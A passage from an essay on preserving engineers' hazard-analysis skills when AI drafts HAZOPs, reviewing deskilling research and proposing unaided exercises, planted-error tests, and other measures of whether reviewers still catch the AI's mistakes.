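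Liu and colleagues propose that quick answers from AI change people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone feels harder than before. An engineer who has watched an AI produce 200 HAZOP rows in 20 minutes might well feel that way about spending a day on one node. But she has more reason to persist than the study's participants, whose pay didn't depend on correct answers and whose errors couldn't endanger anyone. The researchers tested participants immediately after removing the AI, so the effect might have worn off within hours.

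*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) found that when money depended on the answers, people who had used AI were slower afterwards but no less accurate. In the study, 124 adults put six objects in order according to a set of logical rules. Everyone worked alone in the first and last phases. In the middle phase, one group had no help, and the other two could give up points for a hint, with one group giving up more per hint than the other. The hints came from a simulated AI and always gave the correct position of one object.

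Accuracy in the last phase was about the same in all three groups. But people who had been able to buy cheap hints averaged 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had been given no help and 87 for those who had been offered expensive hints. So the cheap hints may have slowed people's learning without preventing it. If the same happened in safety analysis, an engineer might still find the siphon but need more hours to do it, and would miss hazards when the schedule was tight.

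Wu and colleagues also measured how much of their time on each puzzle people spent working alone before asking for help. Those who worked alone for longer improved more. After controlling for this and for initial ability, the number of hints people bought made no clear difference to their improvement. The link between working alone and improvement is only a correlation, but it fits the experiments on blind first assessment, in which people sometimes benefited from thinking before they saw the AI's answer.

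Wu and colleagues used people's performance in the middle phase to predict how well they would perform alone at the end. The predictions were too high for people who had used hints and too low for people who hadn't. A team's good results with AI are therefore a poor guide to what its analysts could do without it.

### Skills that people never learn

The evidence of harm is stronger for beginners because several experiments assigned access to AI at random. Fan, Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied about a thousand high-school mathematics students and gave some of them GPT-4. Those students did 48% better on practice problems, but 17% worse than students without AI on a later exam that everyone took unaided. Another group used the same model, set up to give hints instead of solutions. These students did 127% better on practice problems and showed no detectable loss on the exam.

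The loss can affect working professionals when they learn something new. Fan reports a study by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library, some with AI. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and did not finish their work significantly faster. The AI users who did more of the thinking themselves seemed to learn more, but again they had chosen how to use the AI. Fan also describes a study by Barcaui (2025) in which students who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later.

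Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay about it. Students who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and graders rated the new essays they wrote without AI more highly.

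A likely reason is that most of these students used ChatGPT as a tutor. Contractor and Reyes classed 61% of the AI users as working with the AI, mainly by asking it to explain things, and only 9% as having it do the work for them. The second group handed in better first essays than students without AI, but had no advantage when they wrote alone a week later. AI also gave students more time to read, because they spent less of the session writing.

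*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found a similar split among 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, tracked from 2018 to 2025. Signs of reliance on AI during practice were associated with slower skill growth among ordinary users, but not among those on the rosters of two elite contests. The elite users may have practised differently or been better at learning from any source.

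Experience may matter at work too. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Drafting a patent resembles hazard analysis in some ways, since both require thinking of possibilities that a document should cover. Senior lawyers can compare the AI's draft with hundreds of their own, far more than junior lawyers have written.

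Despite these results, AI could still help teach safety analysis. A trainee could ask it why bleach can siphon through a stopped pump, then look for other places on the site where the same thing could happen. But AI-first review gives her a finished table, much as one version of GPT-4 gave students solutions instead of hints. Fan cautions that nobody has yet randomly assigned how much of the thinking people do themselves, so the explanation is well supported but not proven.

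### Pilots and long periods without practice

Airline pilots are a useful comparison for the long-term effects of AI on analysts' skill, which hour-long experiments can't show. Pilots have flown with automation for decades and must still be able to take over from it. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation.

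The pilots had mostly kept their ability to scan the instruments and fly by hand, even though they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. Without a map display, some lost track of where the aircraft was. Others struggled to decide which navigation step came next or to recognise that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more often while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these mental tasks.

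The researchers had no record of how well the pilots had flown before they used automation, so the experiment doesn't measure a decline. The manual result is also open to dispute. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and his colleagues cite a 2016 study in which heavy use of automation had weakened pilots' manual skills. Still, hazard analysis is much more like the mental tasks than like handling the controls. Working out where the bleach goes when the pump is off and the main is empty is a bit like keeping track of an aircraft's position without a map.

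*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 publications on how much skill people lose when they stop practising altogether. The average loss was 0.01 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores vary) when less than a day had passed since training, and 1.4 after more than a year without practice. If scores follow a bell curve, a loss of 1.4 would leave the average person scoring lower than about 92% of people did when training ended.

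People also lost more skill on mental tasks than on physical ones, and more on tasks that required accuracy than on those that required speed. Hazard analysis is a mental task that depends on accuracy, so it is the kind of task on which people lose skill faster.

An engineer who works with AI probably won't decline at that rate. The 1998 figures describe people who stopped using a skill completely, often soon after learning it, whereas she still reads hazard analyses every week and has many years of experience. However, over several years she could get worse at building fault trees while still reading them well. She might not notice, since her daily work would seldom require her to build one from scratch.

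### What a hazard analyst most risks

The risk depends on when in their career an analyst starts using AI. None of the studies described here followed safety analysts, so any ranking of the three risks relies on evidence from other kinds of work.

An engineer who learned to do HAZOPs by hand is most likely to put in less effort before losing any skill. The experiments by Liu and colleagues show that effort can drop within minutes, and such a drop could explain the Polish result at least as well as lost skill could. Reduced effort should also be the easiest problem to reverse. Skill loss is a slower danger. The evidence from pilots and the research on skill decay make it plausible over several years, particularly in the search for hazards that nobody has listed, but the colonoscopy studies don't show it happening.

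A new engineer may never acquire the skill, which is a more serious risk than losing it because she has no earlier ability to recover. She and her manager may not realise what she is missing, since her worksheets look as good as anyone's with the AI's help and she has never produced an unaided analysis to compare them with.

This risk also grows with time. For some years, a company can have senior engineers who trained without AI make the blind first assessments. As they retire, it will have to choose reviewers from people who have mostly read and corrected AI drafts. If those people never learned to find a siphon on their own, giving them the drawings first and hiding the AI's output will not help much.

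## Planning analysis exercises without AI

Stein recommends unaided exercises "on a defined schedule" but doesn't specify the tasks, the interval or the length. Nobody appears to have tested such a schedule in safety analysis. Klostermann, Conein and colleagues noted in a 2022 review that little is known, even for plant operators, about which refreshers slow the loss of skill in highly automated workplaces. In the most useful experiments, students learned to run a simulated plant, which required them to remember a procedure rather than search for hazards.

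### What kind of practice works

Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, recruited 240 engineering students to learn the start-up of a simulated waste-water plant. The procedure had at least 13 steps, such as opening a valve once a tank had filled, and a time limit of three or four minutes. The students trained for two hours in the first week. In the second week, three-quarters of them had a refresher lasting about half an hour:

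- The practice group started the plant four times and could use the manual.
- The skill-test group had one attempt, after reading that a small town's water supply depended on it.
- The mental-rehearsal group did not operate the plant. They did exercises such as putting the steps in order and finding mistakes in a written procedure.

In the third week, everyone started the plant without help. The table shows the average share of possible mistakes they made:

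| Refresher | Steps in a fixed order | Later steps depend on a temperature | Two sequences at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 26% | 35% | 35% |
| Skill test | 39% | 60% | 48% |
| Mental rehearsal | 42% | 60% | 43% |
| None | 53% | 67% | 64% |

Across the three tasks, refreshers reduced mistakes, and practice worked better than the skill test. The practice group had run the plant four times and the test group only once, so the extra repetitions may explain the difference. Frank and Kluge still suggest that a skill test might be the most worthwhile because it takes less time, although they describe all three refreshers as taking about 30 minutes.

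The mental rehearsal group had especially low output on the second task, producing less than one litre of purified gas on average, compared with 106 litres after practice and 160 after the skill test. Finding mistakes in a written procedure is similar to correcting an AI's draft, so an engineer who only corrects drafts may lose the ability to write an analysis herself.

Kluge and Frank found a similar split in two earlier experiments, reported in *Counteracting skill decay* (2014). Students who practised or demonstrated a start-up kept the skill. Those who rehearsed it mentally or took a knowledge test remembered the procedure but became moderately worse at carrying it out. An engineer quizzed on guide words could likewise remain able to explain a HAZOP but become less able to do one.

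### Which tasks to practise

Rating and calculation suit short exercises with an answer key. An engineer can rate how often the skid's pump diaphragm splits, then compare her rating with the maintenance log. She can calculate the probability of an overdose from a finished fault tree and check the result with software. A dozen such questions might take an afternoon.

Hazard identification needs a longer exercise in which the analyst starts from the drawings and a blank worksheet. Asking her "Can bleach siphon through the idle pump?" would test her knowledge of the physics, but she would miss the hardest part, which is thinking of the question herself. She also needs the operating and maintenance procedures, and enough time to keep looking after she has written down the obvious hazards.

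Building a fault tree falls between the two. The exercise can specify the unwanted event, but the engineer has to trace the wiring herself to discover that the trip signal runs through the controller.

Most of the exercise time should go to finding hazards and building fault trees. Calculation needs the least practice because ordinary software can do it without AI. An occasional rough calculation by hand should be enough to help engineers notice a result that is a hundred times too low.

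The simulator experiment by Casner and colleagues, described earlier, also supports spending exercise time on thinking. Inside Science reports that Casner's team recommends that pilots get extra practice in mental skills, in flight or on a simulator.

### Past cases and live work

In a past-case exercise, the analyst receives a plant's drawings and procedures as they were before an incident. She lists the hazards, then reads what happened. If bleach siphoned into an empty main at another site, for example, she can learn the same day whether she would have foreseen it.

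If an exercise uses a past incident, the analyst may remember it, so famous accidents are useless. The organiser should choose obscure incidents from other sites, remove the names, and ask her afterwards whether she recognised anything. She may also search harder than usual because she knows something went wrong. Including a few cases with no known incident would reduce that effect.

The incident record isn't a complete answer key either. It covers only what happened, so a hazard on her list that isn't in the record may still be correct.

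In a live exercise, an analyst works through a node from a current project without AI, while the AI analyses the same node separately. She can't rely on memory of an old case, and she has to deal with the usual unclear drawings and missing information. But there is no answer key, so the exercise won't reveal a hazard that both she and the AI missed.

A team should use both kinds of exercise. A live exercise can also serve as the blind first assessment of a high-consequence node if the analyst has shown she can do this work unaided. A newcomer's list can add to that assessment but shouldn't replace it.

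### How often to practise

No trial supports a particular interval between hazard analysis exercises. Frank and Kluge limit their results to skills that people haven't used for weeks, and all their participants were beginners. The 1998 review of skill decay described earlier found large losses after more than a year without practice. MITRE's 2021 review of skill-retention research describes a 1962 study in which people kept a complex tracking skill very well but declined after the 14th month. Tracking a moving target depends partly on physical skill, so the ability to find hazards may fade sooner.

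One hazard search every three months is a reasonable starting point, but this is a judgement. It keeps the gaps well below a year, and a small team can probably manage it. If results stay steady for two years, the team could try a longer interval.

There is also little direct evidence that four short exercises work better than one long one. In the 1962 study, spreading out the original training made no significant difference to performance a week later. The better reason to hold four is that they avoid a long gap between exercises and let the analyst apply the feedback from one in the next.

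Experiments on memory often find that people retain material better by recalling it than by studying it again, which psychologists call the testing effect. Most of these experiments used verbal material. Frank and Kluge did not find the effect in their simulated plant, and they describe results for complex skills as inconsistent. So a team shouldn't replace practice with an annual exam.

### How aviation schedules manual practice

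US airlines must train pilots to fly certain manoeuvres by hand, such as slow flight, stall recovery, and an approach with a simulated engine failure. The airline and the captain decide how much pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights.

In its non-binding guidance *Flightpath Management* (2022), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encourages airlines to let pilots fly entire departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically, and potentially whole flights. The captain should decide when this is sensible, considering matters such as weather, traffic and the crew's experience. The FAA advises against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless airlines have validated scientific evidence for them.

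EASA is more cautious. Its bulletin *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), which is also not mandatory, recommends carefully assessing when pilots can practise on commercial flights. It reports that European airlines' policies vary widely. Some require full automation except during take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain altitude. EASA wants airlines to use flight data to check whether manual flying leads to larger or more frequent deviations from normal precision.

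The evidence that these practices preserve skill is indirect. The FAA based its advice on accidents and incidents in which crews had managed the flightpath badly. Casner and colleagues did not compare different amounts of manual practice. Their recommendation of more mental practice is plausible, but their experiment didn't test it.

The FAA warns that pilots know many of the compulsory manual exercises so well that the exercises may not measure their underlying skill. It suggests less familiar tasks, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without the usual guidance. For the same reason, a safety team shouldn't give its analysts the dosing skid to analyze every year.

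The advice against quotas applies less well to safety analysis. A pilot trying to meet a monthly quota might fly by hand in unsuitable conditions, whereas analysing a past case endangers nobody. If the exercise had no fixed date, analysts would also probably put it off to meet project deadlines.

### Working alone and learning from the result

The analyst should do the first part of each exercise alone, even though engineers normally do HAZOPs in teams. A good team list can hide that one member contributed nothing, and people tend to try less hard in groups. Analysts who did the same case can compare their lists afterwards and learn which questions the others asked.

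Feedback should come soon and explain where the search went wrong. An engineer who missed the siphon may never have considered draining the main, in which case she needs more practice with maintenance and start-up. Or she may have considered it but assumed that the non-return valve would stop the bleach. Then she needs someone to explain which way the valve allows liquid to flow.

If an analyst does poorly on an exercise, the lead analyst can give her a different case with more time. If she does much better, she may have been rushed or may not have tried hard the first time. If she doesn't, she can work through several cases with a manual and an experienced colleague before trying another alone. Until then, she shouldn't be the only person making a blind first assessment of a high-consequence node.

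One exercise contains too few hazards to measure an analyst's ability reliably, so a single poor result shouldn't affect the analyst's pay or promotion. If everybody misses the same hazard, the lead analyst should look for a gap in the team's training or documents.

### Practice with an AI that makes mistakes

Analysts also need to practice with the AI present, so that they learn to notice when it is wrong. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that announced and diagnosed faults. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail, but only half saw it fail during training, when it did not announce two of ten faults.

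In the test that followed, the aid did not report the tenth fault. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% missed it, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures. The difference is large, but the numbers of people are small, roughly eight against two. When the aid missed another fault later, the two groups did about equally well (22% and 18% missed it), perhaps because by then everyone had experienced a failure.

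The training did not help when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. About 74% of the students followed it, with similar proportions in both groups. A fifth of those who followed it had looked at all the information needed to prove it wrong. Bahner and colleagues also describe a 2006 experiment with the opposite training. Students who had experienced wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't monitor the system more closely when the aid was silent.

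These results suggest practising with both kinds of error. The AI's draft could omit a serious hazard in one session and contain a fault tree with a wrong gate in another. The students took their test on the same day as their training, so the experiment doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

The training probably won't solve the problem completely. In their 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The 2008 results fit a milder version of that claim, because the training reduced one kind of error and left the other unchanged. The training also can't replace unaided exercises, because an engineer who has learned to doubt a draft still needs the skill to find what it left out.

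### A year for a team of eight

Suppose a water company has six experienced analysts and two newcomers who have never worked without AI. The hours and intervals in this plan are judgements:

| Activity | Each experienced analyst | Each newcomer | Whole team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard search on a past case (7 hours) | 3 times | 8 times | 238 hours |
| Hazard search on a live node (14 hours) | Once | Once | 112 hours |
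| Fault tree and ratings (5 hours) | Once | Twice | 50 hours |
| AI drafts with planted errors (2 hours) | Twice | Twice | 32 hours |
| Feedback from experienced colleagues to newcomers | | | 16 hours |
| Preparing the material | | | 64 hours |
| **Total** | **44 hours** | **84 hours** | **512 hours** |

If each person works 1,600 hours a year, the plan takes 4% of the team's time. Each past case takes six hours of analysis and one hour of feedback. Each live node takes the 12 hours assumed earlier for work without AI, plus two hours to compare the result with the AI's draft.

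The six experienced analysts work in three pairs, which start in January, February and March. Each analyst then does a hazard search every three months, so no more than two are busy with one in the same month. They should rotate through different kinds of equipment, so someone who usually analyses pumps also analyses a tanker delivery or a control system.

Two experienced analysts each prepare four past cases. Each does the exercises on the other's cases, because they already know the answers to their own. The newcomers work through all eight.

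Newcomers need more practice because an occasional refresher can't preserve a skill they don't yet have. The 1962 study in MITRE's review concluded that people's performance at the end of training determined how much they retained. Ruhr University Bochum (2022), summarising the review by Klostermann and colleagues, reports that less experienced employees benefit more from practical exercises than from purely mental repetition.

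Each newcomer should therefore do one past case a month for the first six months. She should do the first unaided, to record what she can do before training. She can then do two with the HAZOP manual and an experienced colleague, and the rest alone. In the second half of the year, she does the remaining two past cases and her first live node. The company should also record an unaided baseline for its experienced analysts, so that it can recognise a later decline.

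None of this works if the team needs an AI to find its own documents. Stein points out that an organisation must keep the underlying data, traditional analysis tools and manual procedures available. For this team, that means:

- current drawings, wiring diagrams and operating procedures that people can open and search without AI
- maintenance logs and incident reports with an ordinary index
- guide words, blank worksheets and an up-to-date manual for each method
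- fault-tree software with any AI assistant switched off

The first exercise of the year can test whether analysts can find records without AI. If an analyst can't find a pump's maintenance history without a chatbot, someone should fix the records index before the next exercise.

### Objections to the plan

The exercises take considerable time. In the earlier example, selective blind review saved 168 hours on a HAZOP compared with analysing every node by hand. Five such HAZOPs a year would save 840 hours, before subtracting the time people spend reading the AI's drafts. The exercises would take about 60% of those 840 hours. If the experienced analysts' six live nodes were also the blind first assessments for one HAZOP, the extra time would fall by 84 hours, to 428. The company could save more time by limiting the full plan to the people who make blind first assessments and the newcomers who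 will eventually replace them.

When an exercise uses live work, the AI analyses the same node and the lead analyst uses both lists. The work would be worse if the unaided list became the final analysis. Under this plan the project still gets the AI's help, but a little later, and the schedule has to allow for that delay or someone will cut the exercise short.

People may also do the exercises just for show. An analyst could copy the structure of an old HAZOP or ask an AI on her phone. Unfamiliar cases make copying harder, and useful feedback gives her a reason to do the work properly. Stein recommends independent audits of whether staff do the exercises and whether anyone evaluates them. An auditor could read a few records and ask the analysts how they reached their findings, because counting completed exercises would reveal very little.

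The hardest objection to answer is that unaided skill will stop mattering as AI improves. Ghanem reports that in the final of a 2025 US competition, systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted software vulnerabilities. An AI might eventually find nearly every hazard that a good analyst could, and these exercises would then be much harder to justify.

Ghanem argues that people would still have to decide what a system ought to do, be accountable for the result, and stop the process if its internal checks might have failed. For the skid, somebody has to decide how much risk of an overdose is acceptable. That is a good reason to keep people who understand hazard analysis, but it doesn't show that each of them needs to do four unaided hazard searches a year.

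The company could use its own results to decide whether to reduce the exercises. It could run each new AI model on the past cases, although the model's training data may include published incidents. Live nodes avoid that problem. If the analysts' unaided lists add no serious hazard to the AI's over three years, the company could reduce the exercises, but it would first have to make sure that the analysts hadn't lost the ability to find what the AI missed.

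## Measuring whether errors are still being caught

A HAZOP with a missing hazard looks like a complete one, so a company can't tell from its finished analyses whether reviewers still catch the AI's errors. It has to test the reviewers, which it can do by planting known errors and counting how many they find. It can also compare blind analyses with AI-first ones, use the overlap between two hazard lists to estimate how many hazards both missed, and keep records of how reviewers behave. Any of these four measures can give a reassuring result while serious errors get through.

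### Planting errors on purpose

Reviewers' detection rate is the share of seeded errors they find. Seeding has an advantage over the other measures because whoever planted the errors knows what reviewers should find. Stein suggests that a falling detection rate in blind tests may be an early sign of automation bias, which ordinary checks of the AI's accuracy would not reveal.

A safety team could seed an AI-written HAZOP in five steps:

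1. **Write realistic errors.** The best source is the AI's own past mistakes, which the reconciliation tables from earlier projects record. For the dosing skid, an organiser might lower the frequency score for a split pump diaphragm or cite a test report for the wrong software version. About half of the errors should be deletions. If the AI's draft lists the siphon, the organiser removes that row and renumbers the rest.
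2. **Seal the key.** The organiser lists every change next to the original text and gives the dated list to two people who take no part in the review.
3. **Seed a copy.** The original draft stays in a locked file. The reviewer gets the altered copy, which nobody may use for design or maintenance. Some nodes contain no seeded errors, as a check on reviewers who object to everything.
4. **Score the review before discussing it.** A key holder compares the reviewer's comments with the list. "Consider maintenance hazards" doesn't count as finding the siphon.
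5. **Remove the errors before release.** A key holder builds the final version from the locked draft and adds the reviewer's genuine corrections. Software then confirms that every altered entry has its original text back and that every deleted row has returned. The document system blocks release until the other key holder has signed off this comparison.

The last step has to start from the locked draft because someone searching the altered copy for leftover errors could find a wrong score but not a deleted row. The reviewer must also read the restored entries before release, since she has not yet judged them.

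Ghanem recommends keeping such test material confidential and replacing it regularly, because anyone who learns the answers can score well without having the skill.

### Planted threats at airports

Airports have far more data on planted errors than any safety team could collect. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. If the security officer presses a button to report it, the system immediately displays a message that the threat was artificial. She then has to examine the bag again without the added image.

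*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,199,838 planted threat images that 728 officers at a European airport saw between 2015 and 2019. The system added a threat to the X-ray images of 2.9% of bags. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items through security. In nearly 1,200 of these tests, officers who scored one standard deviation higher on the planted images had almost 50% higher odds of finding the real item.

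However, officers found only 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower rate than for the planted images. Planted errors can therefore help a company compare people or periods, but their detection rate may overstate the rate for real errors.

One reason could be that some planted images look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 officers on 600 images. About one image in six had a visible flaw, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to the laptop and belt in the same tray. They estimate that without badly aligned threats, the airport's miss rate would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%. The difference is small, but a gap in the row numbers of a HAZOP could reveal a deleted row much more clearly.

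Familiarity may also raise scores. The average detection rate at the airport rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether officers had become more skilled or had started to recognise the images. As more officers approached a perfect score, good officers also became harder to tell from weaker ones. A reliability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between officers. Reaching that level took 93 images per officer in the first half-year and 189 in the last.

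Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for an individual. Reaching that level took between 159 and 324 planted images. Airport security officers saw an average of 345 each in half a year. A hazard analyst might see ten seeded errors in a whole year, so her score would be mostly luck.

### Why people miss rare errors

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

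The same thing seems to happen to experts at work. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists at a US hospital. They gave the cases fictitious names and records and kept them out of official reports. A radiologist learned that a case was planted only when she tried to file an abnormal report on it. None of the radiologists reported recognising a planted case.

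The planting was spread over nine months to keep cancers rare, at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in one session, where half of the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six radiologists in the later session, and the other eight were each found by at least one. The radiologists knew that the later session was a study, so the rarity of cancer may not explain the whole difference.

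Eye-tracking studies offer one explanation for why people miss rare targets. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people who rarely encounter a target look at fewer objects and decide sooner that nothing is there. They also become more reluctant to report a doubtful object. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes instead that people's attention drifts when targets are rare.

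All of these tasks involve looking at pictures, usually for seconds or minutes, so the percentages don't transfer to a HAZOP. But an engineer could plausibly search less carefully after reading many good drafts. If so, improving the AI would make its remaining errors harder to catch, because reviewers would come across errors less often. A test draft full of seeded errors would also overstate the detection rate, as the later session did for the radiologists. The team should seed only a few errors in each test draft and include some drafts with none.

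Planting errors may also keep reviewers alert. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to look for a letter T among similar shapes, where a tenth of the ordinary displays contained one. Students found more of these rare Ts when the researchers scattered 50 extra displays, each with a T and feedback, among 250 ordinary ones. False alarms remained very uncommon.

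In a second experiment, students looked for both T and O, and the benefit depended on how often each letter appeared in the extra displays. A company that seeds only wrong ratings might therefore train its reviewers to look for wrong ratings while they still miss the siphon.

Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening. A company should therefore use seeding mainly for measurement and not rely on it to improve vigilance.

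### How many seeded errors are enough

Suppose reviewers found 80% of seeded errors last year and the company wants to know whether the rate has fallen to 60%. It accepts a 5% risk of seeing a change when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall of that size. The number of seeded errors it needs in each year is approximately:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 78

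The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% risk and the 80% chance. The middle part describes how much luck affects the two rates, and the company divides by the square of the fall it wants to detect. It therefore needs about 80 errors a year. With 20, it would detect that fall about three times in ten. To detect a smaller fall, from 80% to 70%, it would need about 290.

No single analyst can review that many, so the company has to pool results. In the plan described earlier, eight analysts each review two drafts with planted errors each year. Five errors in each draft would give 80 planted errors a year.

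The 80 errors should be as varied as possible. If all eight analysts get the same ten errors, one unusually hard error can change the result by ten percentage points. Both years also need a similar mix of easy and hard errors, or the detection rate may change even if the reviewers haven't. Pooling the results can also hide a decline in one analyst's performance. If one analyst's detection rate falls from 80% to 20% while the other seven stay the same, the team's rate falls by only 7.5 points.

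A perfect score is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose reviewers catch all 30 of 30 seeded errors. If they missed 10% of such errors on average, the chance of this result would be 0.9^30, or about 4%. If they missed 5%, it would be about 21%. The company can therefore be about 95% confident that the miss rate is below 10%, but not that it is below 5%. Tan approximates this limit as three divided by the number of tests, provided that no test has failed.

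The limit also applies only to errors like the seeded ones. Finding 30 wrong ratings tells the company nothing about missing hazards.

### Comparing blind and AI-first analyses

A company can test whether seeing the AI's draft narrows its reviewers' search. One engineer analyses a node without seeing the draft, while another reviews the AI's draft of the same node. The lead analyst counts the real hazards each engineer found that the AI had missed. The engineers swap roles for the next node, so that differences in their ability don't decide the result.

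Suppose that over four nodes, the blind analyses contain 12 hazards missing from the AI's drafts, and the AI-first reviews contain five such hazards. The AI-first reviewers then found 42% as many of the AI's omissions as the blind analysts did (5 ÷ 12). The company can calculate this ratio without knowing how many hazards exist in total. Siddique could only guess this ratio, which is the value m in his formula for AI-first review.

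The test takes little extra work if the company already does blind first assessments, because it only has to add an AI-first review of the same nodes. Both engineers need the same amount of time, or the test will measure the effect of the extra time as well as the effect of the draft.

An equal result could mean that the AI's draft doesn't narrow people's search, but it could also mean that the blind analysts aren't trying or that the AI left little to find. If both engineers miss the siphon, the comparison won't reveal it. A blind analyst can also appear to do better because some entries are generic or describe a hazard in the AI's draft under another name, so the lead analyst should match the lists without knowing who wrote each one.

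Four nodes are too few to settle the question, but companies that used the same procedure could combine their counts.

### Estimating what nobody found

Comparing two independent lists of hazards can give a rough estimate of how many hazards are missing from both. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark some fish, release them, and count how many marked fish turn up in the next catch.

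Suppose one reviewer finds 20 hazards in a node, another finds 15, and ten appear on both lists. The first reviewer found ten of the other's 15, or two-thirds. If she also found two-thirds of all the hazards, the total is 20 ÷ ⅔, or 30. The general formula is:

first list × second list ÷ hazards on both = 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

Together the reviewers found 25 different hazards (20 + 15 − 10) of an estimated 30, so about five remain unfound. Even if all the assumptions hold, chance alone means the true total could be anywhere from 25 to about 36.

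The calculation assumes that the reviewers' misses are independent. If both find the same hazards easy and the same ones hard, their lists overlap more than independent lists would, and the estimate is too low. Suppose the node has 40 hazards, including ten that neither reviewer would think of, such as the siphon. The lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 30, but 15 hazards would remain unfound instead of five.

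This takes little dependence between the reviewers. In the example, the first reviewer misses half of the 40 hazards and the second misses 62.5%. If they missed hazards independently, we would expect them to miss about 31% in common. They actually miss 37.5% in common, so the coincident-failure ratio (ρ) is only 1.2.

Other problems make the estimate too high. If an instrument engineer concentrates on the controls and a technician concentrates on maintenance, their lists may hardly overlap even if they have found nearly everything between them. The estimate is also too high if the lead analyst fails to notice that entries on the two lists describe the same hazard. Missing four such matches reduces the overlap from ten to six and raises the estimate to 50.

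An estimate of five unfound hazards justifies more work on the node, but an estimate of zero doesn't justify stopping. The formula works only with lists made separately. If a reviewer has read the AI's draft before making her list, the overlap between her list and the AI's partly reflects how much of the draft she accepted.

### Records of how reviewers behave

Document systems can record how often reviewers accept or disagree with AI entries and how long they take. These records take little effort to collect and are available every week, but they provide only indirect evidence that reviewers are finding errors.

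Ghanem's framework for software security includes a table of the conditions under which human review works, with an indicator for each. The last column below adapts it to hazard analysis:

| Condition | Ghanem's indicator | Warning sign in a hazard analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Unaided detection of seeded errors | An analyst misses most known hazards in a past case |
| Time | Typical review time against time available; length of the queue | Reviewers get one day for a table that takes two to check |
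| Information | Missing fields in decision records | Rows cite no drawing or log |
| Judgement before the AI's answer | Share of decisions with an earlier record; disagreement rate | Some high-consequence nodes have no sealed record |
| Vigilance | Detection of seeded errors over time; rate of changes against the AI's error rate | Reviewers change almost nothing |
| Organisational independence | Reporting lines; register of conflicts of interest | The reviewer works for the manager responsible for the deadline |
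| Authority to halt | Time taken to halt in exercises; log of drills | Nobody knows who can block the release of an analysis |

It is especially useful to compare the number of rows reviewers change with the number that are wrong. Suppose the lead analyst carefully checks a random sample of AI-written rows and finds that 8% are wrong. At that rate, about 80 of 1,000 rows would be wrong. If reviewers changed only ten rows, they caught at most ten of those errors. Ghanem goes further and says that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing at all.

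A higher rate of changes doesn't prove that reviewers are catching errors, since they could have changed 80 rows and corrected only the wording. If the AI improves, a falling rate may be what the company should expect. The rate also doesn't show whether hazards such as the siphon are missing from the analysis.

Short review times are more informative than long ones. If a reviewer approves 200 rows in two hours, she has averaged 36 seconds on each, too little to check drawings for most of them. Twenty hours would have been enough, but she may have left the file open while she did something else. She may also have spent the time on checks that could not expose an error, as many people did in the programming study described earlier.

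Stein therefore wants organisations to look at the quality of recorded disagreements as well as their number. He also warns that reviewers' behaviour when a company introduces an AI tool may not predict their behaviour two years later. Setting targets for these records would be a mistake, because an engineer who must disagree with 5% of rows can meet the target just by rewording that many.

### What an outside assessor should ask

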